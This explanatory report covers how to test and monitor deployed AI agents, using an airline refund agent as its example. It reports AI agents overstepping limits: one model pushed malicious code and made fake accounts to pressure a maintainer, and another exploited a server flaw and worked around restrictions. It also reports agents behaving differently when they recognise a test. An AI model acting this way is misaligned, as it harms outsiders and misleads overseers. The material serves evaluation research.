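- the original run, so that it could repeat or adapt real results, including temporary failures
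- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands and return the actual results
- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model the start of a conversation and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid they tested helped by itself, and the benefits added up.

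This discriminator was based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger one might still have detected differences. Even if each simulated run looks realistic, misbehaviour can also occur at the wrong rate across the runs. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 repeat its own runs with simulated tools. Its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in the real runs, and the differences were only just within the margins of error.

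The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues do not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so their accuracy figures all come from ChatGPT conversations. There is good evidence that simulated tools can look realistic, but much less evidence that using them leads to accurate forecasts of agents' behaviour.

The airline's job would be easier in one respect, because its agent's tools mostly act on a single booking database. The airline could restore a copy of the database as it was at the start of each conversation and let the agent change the copy. It would not need a language model to invent bookings, but it would still need one to play the customer in any test longer than one reply.

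### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. This public collection contains chats with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to share. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat. The WildChat results correctly identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

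In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) applied the same method to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Old conversations can also bring out a new model's faults. GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often on WildChat messages written more than a year before its release as it did in real use.

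The method did much worse on six categories closely related to agents' work, including misreporting tool results and claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that raw errors in these categories were about 37 times those in the others. The exact figure is uncertain, because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all misaligned behaviour. A large difference would not be surprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and WildChat contains little tool use. An airline, for example, could not use WildChat to predict how often an agent will issue wrongful refunds.

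Outside researchers also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error in judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers. Eleven of them had scores from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that generates artificial scenarios to look for serious misbehaviour such as deception. For those eleven, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. One explanation may be that ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Another may be that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as poor instruction following, in which case the agreement is little evidence about serious misbehaviour. Sheahan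 and Carroll do not know which explanation is right.

### Can models recognise a test?

Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests, because everything before the last reply is real. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, using three measures of evaluation awareness. They compared real and simulated conversations against alignment tests for deception or cheating and capability tests in subjects such as coding and mathematics.

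| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detector classes the trajectory as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 99–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% | 0% |
| The model reasons about how it is overseen or scored | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The detector in the first row was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read finished trajectories, so it measures what the model can recognise when asked rather than what it notices while working. The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of its false alarms were real conversations in which people were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

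The other two measures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they miss any recognition it does not write down. They also vary greatly between tests. The 27% figure comes mostly from one test, which supplied more than half of the trajectories in its group and had a rate of 44%. In 13 of the group's 15 tests, the rate was 4% or lower.

Developers who monitor agents also typically rely on the agents' written reasoning and actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its results indicate several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

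### Does recognising a test change what an agent does?

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would with a real customer. Suppose an agent recognises a share r of its tests. It breaks a rule at rate m₁ in the tests it recognises and at rate m₀ in everything else. The test then measures

r × m₁ + (1 − r) × m₀

If m₁ and m₀ are equal, the test result is accurate even if the agent recognises every test. But suppose the airline's agent recognises 90% of its tests, breaks a rule in 1% of those, and breaks one in 4% of all other conversations. The measured rate is then 1.3%, while the rate with real customers is 4%.

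The detector and reasoning measures are only evidence about r. Williams and colleagues also had models read GPT-5.2's reasoning and judge whether thoughts about being tested had affected its decisions. The apparent influence was much greater in alignment tests than in real use. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its decision, so an experiment that changes what the model believes gives stronger evidence.

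*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tasks were long, and in each the agent met a warning, restriction or other obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models had lower success rates in the tests, contrary to the usual worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for.

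Hsu and Arnesen then told agents that they were in a test, which made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose did change their success rate substantially, and the true purpose and a false one changed it in opposite directions. For example, in an airline test where the identity check fails, an agent might assume that the test is about helping the customer no matter what and open the booking anyway, whereas a real customer would give it no reason to guess at a hidden purpose.

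This suggests that a model's beliefs about what a test rewards can matter more than whether it recognises the test. The experiment covered only one kind of safety decision, so it does not show that recognising a test is harmless in general. The comparison with real use also depends on how well the researchers matched the two sets of decisions.

### Tests on the live internet

Evaluators can make a test more realistic by letting the agent use the real internet, but then its mistakes can affect real people. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models through two cybersecurity challenges with internet access. Its August report, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts. They occurred in 10 of the attempts, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). AISI (2026) later explained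 that, in the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

Ten attempts out of 122 is about 8%, but not a forecast for ordinary use. Out-Law News reports that AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. It had also given the agents internet access without telling them what was off limits there. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) argues from the published instructions that the agents found loopholes rather than breaking rules. That is a fair criticism of the instructions. But an airline's instructions will also fail to forbid many things that no employee would think of doing, so it is useful to know how an agent behaves when its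 instructions don't cover something.

The same page describes an agent that left material online, which later agents found and used. Runs on the live internet can therefore influence each other, but the usual statistics for repeated tests assume that runs are independent.

Researchers also disagree about what the agents' actions mean, because the agents may have thought the people involved were not real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important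 evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic found something similar when it analysed incidents from cybersecurity tests. When it edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognised the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

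Agents also took unintended actions in less hostile settings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data and tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less serious than in the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

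These cases are relevant to the airline because some of them arose during internal use rather than in a test. They also involved flaws in real websites, which the designer of a simulated website would have had to anticipate. The airline's agent might meet a similar obstacle when a partner's website fails to show a booking, and a test with a perfectly working website would not reveal what the agent would do next.

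Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic had already added a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Cutting web access protects outsiders, but it also makes tests less like the conditions many agents work in. Simulated tools with read-only access to real services could restore some realism without letting an agent submit a real form.

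## Do test results still hold after the agent changes?

Suppose the airline tested its refund agent in March and wants to rely on the results in June. By then, the provider may have updated the model, the airline may have edited the instructions, and the agent may have stored notes on thousands of conversations. Some of the March results may therefore no longer hold.

### What can change under the same name

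| What changes | Can the airline see it? | A claim it could invalidate |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Only if the provider announces it or the airline chose it | "The agent handles 94% of conversations correctly" |
| The instructions | Yes, except for any that the provider adds | "It wrongly grants 3% of refund requests" |
| The tools | Yes, unless another company runs them | "No refund exceeds the price paid" |
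| The permissions | Yes, if the airline keeps track of them | "The agent has no other way to pay customers" |
| The stored memory | It can read the notes but can't see their effect | Any rate measured with an empty memory |
| The users | Only gradually, through their messages | "Next month's wrongful refunds will number 50 to 120" |

A new model can change π(a | h), the probability of each action, after any history, so none of the rates the airline has measured can be assumed to hold. The limit on refunds still holds because it depends on the refund tool's code and the agent's permissions. A careless edit to the refund tool could remove that limit while the agent still scored 94%.

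### Updates to the model

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether 1,000 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called nearly all 1,000 composite, so it did about as well as random guessing. It would have scored almost 100% on a test containing only composite numbers. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

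Those were dated versions that customers could choose between. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) instead tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name in OpenAI's API (the interface other companies' software uses to access its models). In long conversations with a simulated user who held delusional or conspiratorial ideas, the model's behaviour completely reversed between the two tests. The name ended in "latest", which gave customers some warning that the model behind it could change.

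In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints for unannounced changes, where each endpoint is a model as served by one provider. They sent the letter "x" to each endpoint every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

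No provider confirmed these changes. Two that the researchers contacted did not reply, and two declined to give details, although one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. New hardware or software may also shift token probabilities, and such a shift might not change any decision the airline cares about.

### Variation within one release

A model's behaviour can change between releases as well as when a new model is released. Williams and colleagues, who forecast misbehaviour by replaying ChatGPT conversations, also measured how much misbehaviour rates varied during a single deployment of a model. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between successive deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger, so the largest shifts came with new models.

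OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's standing instructions and made other adjustments during these periods, so the comparison can't separate changes in users from changes in the agent. Chance probably contributed too. The GPT-5.2 sample covered about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks. At its rate of 5 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000, an average week would contain only one or two.

An airline that retests only when the provider announces a new model could therefore miss many changes of ordinary size. The rate of hateful content also rose and fell across four successive models, from 11 to 38, 18 and then 39 per 100,000 replies, so a good result for one model gave little assurance about the next.

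### Accumulated memory and self-modification

An agent with a memory can change even if its model and instructions stay the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. One simulation with ten queries per test shows that a single conversation can have this effect, but not how often it does.

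The same researchers let a coding agent build up a memory of strategies from ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9%.

Some agents also modify their own workflows or generate their own training tasks. Shao and colleagues used an automated search to improve a coding agent's workflow, which resulted in the agent generating three answers and combining them. After this seemingly harmless change, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the combining step favoured detailed answers even when they were harmful. Models that trained on tasks they had generated also became less safe.

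Violations can rise over time for reasons other than memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran agents on an Enron employee's mailbox from the period leading up to the energy company's collapse. Violations rose for agents with and without memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions. They tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting it store anything new, and then repeated the requests with no memory. In two artificial office settings, designs that search widely through old notes came to produce violations caused by memory on 30% to 50% of requests. For a design that favours recent notes, the rate stayed mostly between 10% and 20%. The researchers chose requests that had already caused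 violations in a pilot, so these figures are not forecasts for ordinary use. But the same mechanism could easily affect the airline, whose agent might copy one customer's details into a reply to another.

Memories can also change how an agent uses its tools. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models stored notes about a user's private habits, such as hating to wait, before unrelated professional tasks. These notes worsened 38% to 83% of critical tool settings, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. The researchers had refined the scenarios to make the effect as large as possible, so these figures are worst cases.

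### Comparing two versions

After a known change, the usual check is a regression test, which repeats a fixed set of earlier tests to see whether anything has got worse. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a fresh set of requests each time. This helps because developers who keep adjusting an agent until it passes the same tests may improve little else. The paper measures the difference between versions t and t + 1 as

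D = P[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering or handing the customer to staff. The measure counts improvements and failures alike, and it does not detect a change in a reply's content if the outcome type stays the same.

With a random policy, D is above zero even if nothing has changed. If the agent grants a refund in 3% of replays of a conversation, two replays disagree with probability 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same version to measure how much they differ by chance. A study that finds no change should also state how large a change it could have missed. By the formula for comparing two agents, detecting a rise in violations from 1% to 3% takes about 760 runs of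 each version, so finding no significant difference after 200 runs is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

Running both versions on the same conversations makes a difference between them easier to detect. Suppose the old version fails 60 of 1,000 conversations and the new version fails 80. If each version ran a separate set of conversations and the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. Now suppose both versions ran the same 1,000 conversations, and 50 of them failed with both. Then 30 failed only with the new version and 10 only with the old. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

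An overall score can hide a change that affects only some kinds of request. *CASPER* (2026) therefore groups related tests and tracks each group. The airline could, for example, keep separate scores for refunds, identity checks and rebookings.

Switching a model's reasoning on or off can also change how it behaves. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. An airline that tests its agent with reasoning on, then turns reasoning off to save money, could therefore release an agent that behaves in ways the test didn't reveal. Kaplan caused the harmful behaviour deliberately, and a larger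 model might behave differently.

If the airline doesn't know whether the model has changed, it can compare outputs from two dates. Chauvin and colleagues use a permutation test:

1. Collect N replies to the same short prompt on each date.
2. Average the log probability of each token on each date, and let S be the average gap between the two sets of averages.
3. Pool the 2N replies, split them at random into two equal groups, and recompute S. Repeat many times.
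4. If few of these random splits give a value as large as the real S, conclude that the model or the system running it has changed.

In experiments on small open models, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, the method needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. Comparing the text of replies works with any provider but is less sensitive. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that one such test detected compressed copies of small models less than 20% of the time, and that differences in the software used to run a model could cause false results.

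### Tests that allow constant checking

The airline could also monitor real conversations for a rise in violations. But each time it repeats an ordinary test, it risks another false alarm. If a weekly test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the airline checks the results.

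Suppose the agent broke a rule in 1% of conversations in March, and the airline wants to know if the rate rises to 3%. The evidence for a rise starts at 1. After each conversation, the airline multiplies it by the probability of the result at a 3% rate, divided by its probability at a 1% rate:

- for a violation, 0.03/0.01 = 3
- for a clean conversation, 0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98

An alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20. If the true rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, so the expected evidence stays at 1. The chance of the evidence ever reaching 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%, by a theorem called Ville's inequality.

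If the true rate is 3%, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

per conversation. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 230 conversations on average. The exact average is nearer 260, because the violation that triggers the alarm usually carries the evidence past 20. Smaller rises take much longer to detect. At a true rate of 2%, the alarm takes about 1,700 conversations, and below about 1.8% it may never sound.

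The test is also slow if the agent changes late. After 1,000 conversations at the old rate, the evidence has typically fallen to about 1/10,000, and an alarm would then take more than 900 conversations at the new rate. A CUSUM test avoids this by resetting the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The average delay is then at most about 260 conversations, whenever the change happens. But the airline loses the 5% guarantee and should expect a false alarm every two or three thousand conversations. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and delay.

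Mistakes by the grader can cause a false alarm. If violations still occur in 1% of conversations, a grader that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of good conversations would flag about 2.9% of all conversations, and the evidence would rise almost as if violations had tripled. The airline therefore has to set its baseline to the rate of flags rather than the rate of violations, and start again if the grader changes.

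If the airline doesn't know the old rate, it can compare the two versions directly. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) gives a sequential test for this, which limits false alarms and lets the airline choose how large a shift to tolerate.

### When to retest, and what to reuse

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that operators suspend an agent as soon as its model version changes and restore it only after it passes validation again. This is reasonable for an agent that can pay out money, but the airline has to know that the version has changed, and its customers can't use the agent until it passes. If the provider still offers the old version, the airline can keep using it while testing the new one.

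*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests after any change to the model, the prompt templates or the way the system ranks retrieved documents, and after major updates to the documents themselves. The airline could use these tests as a first check and retest fully after a change that could affect most decisions, such as a new model, rewritten instructions or a different reasoning setting. It should run the first check even after a short edit, because Angell and colleagues found that small changes in wording can alter a model's risk by orders of magnitude. If the agent gains a new permission, the airline should recheck every guarantee that relied on the agent not having it. The agent's memory can change between releases, so the airline would have to test copies of it at regular intervals, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did.

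The airline can reuse its test conversations, its records of past failures and any limit that the tools enforce, provided the tools and permissions are the same. Old failure rates are a useful first guess at the new ones. Of the 27 rates of forbidden content that Williams and colleagues tracked from one release to the next, about half changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but 4 changed by a factor of more than three.

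Bounds on rare failures are much harder to reuse. The new version's failure rate is at most the old version's rate plus the share of conversations in which only the new version fails. To show that this share is below 1 in 100,000, the airline would need about 300,000 runs of the new version without a failure, as many as if it had never tested the old one.

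## What does behaviour reveal about an agent's beliefs and objectives?

An airline's past tests of its agent reveal little about how the agent will behave in situations the tests didn't cover. The airline could predict more if it knew what the agent was trying to achieve and what it believed, which is how people usually predict each other. But many combinations of aims and beliefs lead to the same behaviour in testing and to different behaviour later.

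### Treating an agent as if it had goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whether or not bears actually hold that belief.

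Levine finds it increasingly useful to attribute goals to AI agents, despite an old objection that software has no goals and that any goal belongs to its operator. He accepts the objection for calculators and compilers, but when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In his example of a thermostat, the attributed goal predicts behaviour only while the wiring stays the same. The thermostat acts as if it wanted a warm room, but if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep cooling a cold room.

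### One behaviour, many objectives

Researchers usually write an objective as a reward function, R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. For a customer-service agent, the state can be the whole history. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, for some discount γ between 0 and 1.

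Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding an agent's reward from its policy and the way the environment responds to its actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because all policies are equally good under it.

Many less trivial rewards also fit. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

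R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of T steps, the added terms come to

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each step subtracts what the step before it added. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes as the run gets longer, or at once if Φ is zero in the final state. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run began. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

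For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 once the airline's agent has checked a customer's identity and 0 before the check and after the conversation ends. The agent gains an extra 4.5 for the check and loses 5 when it closes the conversation one step later. Discounted by one step, that loss is worth 4.5, which cancels the gain. An agent with these extra rewards seems to value identity checks for their own sake, but if it chooses optimally, no test of its behaviour can distinguish it from an optimal agent without them.

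This change is called potential shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result to observers with certain kinds of knowledge about the environment.

### When the ambiguity matters

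Potential shaping is harmless to an airline that only wants to predict an optimal agent, but other kinds of ambiguity are not. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed this by working out what different kinds of data reveal about a reward.

An agent that sometimes takes worse actions can reveal more about its objectives than one that always takes the best action, which reveals only which action is best. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that an action's probability is proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's value relative to the best action and β measures how consistently the agent picks better actions. After looking up the ill customer's ticket, the refund agent explains the rule with probability 0.90 and pays her with probability 0.03. Under this model, explaining is worth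 ln(0.90/0.03)/β, or 3.4/β, more than paying.

Even if we know such an agent's complete policy, we can't detect two kinds of change to its reward. One is potential shaping. The other shifts reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose that rebooking pleases 80% of customers and annoys 20%. Rebooking then has an average reward of 0.8 whether the agent gets 1 for each pleased customer or 4 for each annoyed customer. If handing the customer to staff is worth 0.6, the agent will prefer to rebook in both cases.

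Now suppose the replacement flights get worse, so rebooking pleases only half the customers. Rebooking is then worth 0.5 to the first agent, so that agent hands customers to staff, but it is worth 2 to the second, which therefore keeps rebooking. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the results of an action change, a reward learned from the old behaviour may give that action any average value in the new environment. Their proof allows rewards to depend on the result of an action, as they do here.

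### Why simplicity does not settle it

The refund agent might pay the ill customer because it aims to satisfy customers, or because it aims to follow the rules but misreads fare codes. A better fare lookup would stop the refunds only in the second case. The airline has to judge both the agent's competence and its objective to choose between these explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, with humans in mind. They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is its reward and p is its planner. The planner, which includes any biases and mistakes, turns a reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). For every reward, some planner yields π, so without assumptions about the planner, behaviour does not rule out any reward.

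Scientists usually deal with such freedom by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argued that it fails here, in four steps:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to compute the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Three absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy. In one, the agent wants nothing and just follows π. In another, it is perfectly rational and values exactly the actions it takes. In the last, it is perfectly irrational and hates every action it takes.
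3. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given leaves the behaviour the same. This adds very little to the program, so a reasonable account of an agent's wants is about as simple as its exact opposite.
4. The reasonable account also has to describe the agent's biases in detail, so it is probably more complex than the absurd ones.

The second and third steps assume a programming language in which these operations are short. The fourth is a conjecture, and the evidence offered for it is about people. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of their preferences would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. An AI agent's errors may be as intricate as people's, but this evidence doesn't show that.

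More data alone can't solve this problem, since it remains even when the observer knows the entire policy. But people often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational, so they must share assumptions that don't come only from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann think a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, might be sufficient.

Suppose an airline's agent refunds ill customers, and the airline wants to know whether this is because it misreads their tickets. The airline could give the agent a quiz on fare codes and, if it scored 99%, sensibly conclude that misreading isn't the reason. But the airline would also be assuming, without noticing, that the agent tried its best in the quiz.

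Assumptions about the planner can also be wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider a fully accurate model of human choice unrealistic and ask how much error an inference can tolerate. They cite experiments in which a wrong model of the planner led to large errors in the inferred reward, while a more accurate model led to smaller ones. Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

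### When the objective is known but the beliefs are not

Bellot and colleagues avoid these problems in their main results by assuming that the observer knows the agent's objective and that the agent always picks the decision it expects to be best. They then ask how well the observer could predict the agent's behaviour in a new environment.

Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as an internal world model, a set of equations that computes each variable, such as a patient's recovery, from other variables and hidden random factors. To predict the effect of setting a variable to a given value, the agent replaces that variable's equation with the value and recalculates the other variables. The researchers claim only that the agent behaves as if it contained such equations, not that it actually does.

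The agent is *grounded* in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for everything observable there, whichever decision the agent takes. An observer who knows the agent is grounded can rule out any model that doesn't fit the data, but many models usually fit. Let Y be the agent's utility, scaled from 0 to 1. The *preference gap* between decisions d and d* is the expected Y under d minus the expected Y under d*, with both expectations taken under the agent's model of the new environment.

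The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better in every remaining model. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

Their first theorem covers a new environment that fixes some variable Z at the value z. Let c be whatever else the agent sees before deciding. For each decision d, the observer needs three numbers from the old environment:

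- w_d, the share of cases with both c and z
- m_d, the average utility in those cases
- u_d, the share of cases in which Z has some value other than z

The worst that d could be is

L(d) = m_d × w_d / (w_d + u_d)

and the best that d* could be is

U(d*) = (m_d* × w_d* + u_d*) / (w_d* + u_d*)

The observer can rule out d* exactly when L(d) is greater than U(d*) for some other decision d. Nobody has seen how the cases counted in u turn out when Z is z, so L is calculated as if they all end badly and U as if they all end well.

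### Two models that fit the same data

In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and there are five equally common types of patient, which the observer can't tell apart. The AI is about to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Each cell in the last three columns shows first whether the patient recovers with treatment 0, and second whether they recover with treatment 1.

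| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Observed, both models | Model A, pressure fixed at 1 | Model B, pressure fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

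Both models match the observed data perfectly. They also agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is 1 anyway, but disagree about types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen with a blood pressure of 1. An AI with model A would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, while an AI with model B would choose treatment 0.

The theorem shows how wide the uncertainty is. There is no further context c here, so both denominators are 1. In the data, 40% of patients have blood pressure 1. Of all patients, 40% have blood pressure 1 and recover with treatment 1, while 20% have blood pressure 1 and recover with treatment 0. So

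- the gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4
- the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

The observer could rule out one treatment only if the lower bound for the other were positive. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either.

No recovery rates could have changed this. When the decision doesn't affect Z and there is no other context, the condition simplifies to

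m_d − m_d* > u / (1 − u)

The condition can't be met if z occurs in half of all cases or fewer, because the right-hand side is then at least 1 and the difference between two success rates can't exceed 1. It is easy to meet when z is already common. Suppose that 95% of the airline's customers have flexible tickets and the airline makes every ticket flexible. If offering a new date satisfies 90% of flexible-ticket customers and handing them to staff satisfies 50%, the difference of 0.4 is far above the required 0.05, so the observer could rule out handing customers over.

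These bounds cover every model that fits the data, including very strange ones. They show that the medical AI might choose either treatment, not that both are equally likely. An observer who assumes that the AI learned an ordinary medical model could predict more, but the extra predictions would rest on that assumption rather than on behaviour.

### Weaker assumptions, fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues repeated the calculation under other assumptions:

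| Assumption | Lower bound for treatment 1 over 0 | Lower bound for treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, blood pressure fixed at 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The AI's probabilities may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a closely related objective | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Blood pressure is 1 in 90% of new patients, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way | −1.00 | −1.00 |

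In the second row, the AI's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, which is the largest error in the probability of any event. In the third row, when a patient recovers by the observer's measure, the AI's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time. A bound of −1 means that the observer has learned nothing about the choice from the AI's behaviour. If the AI ignores small differences in value, the observer would need a bound above some positive threshold rather than above zero.

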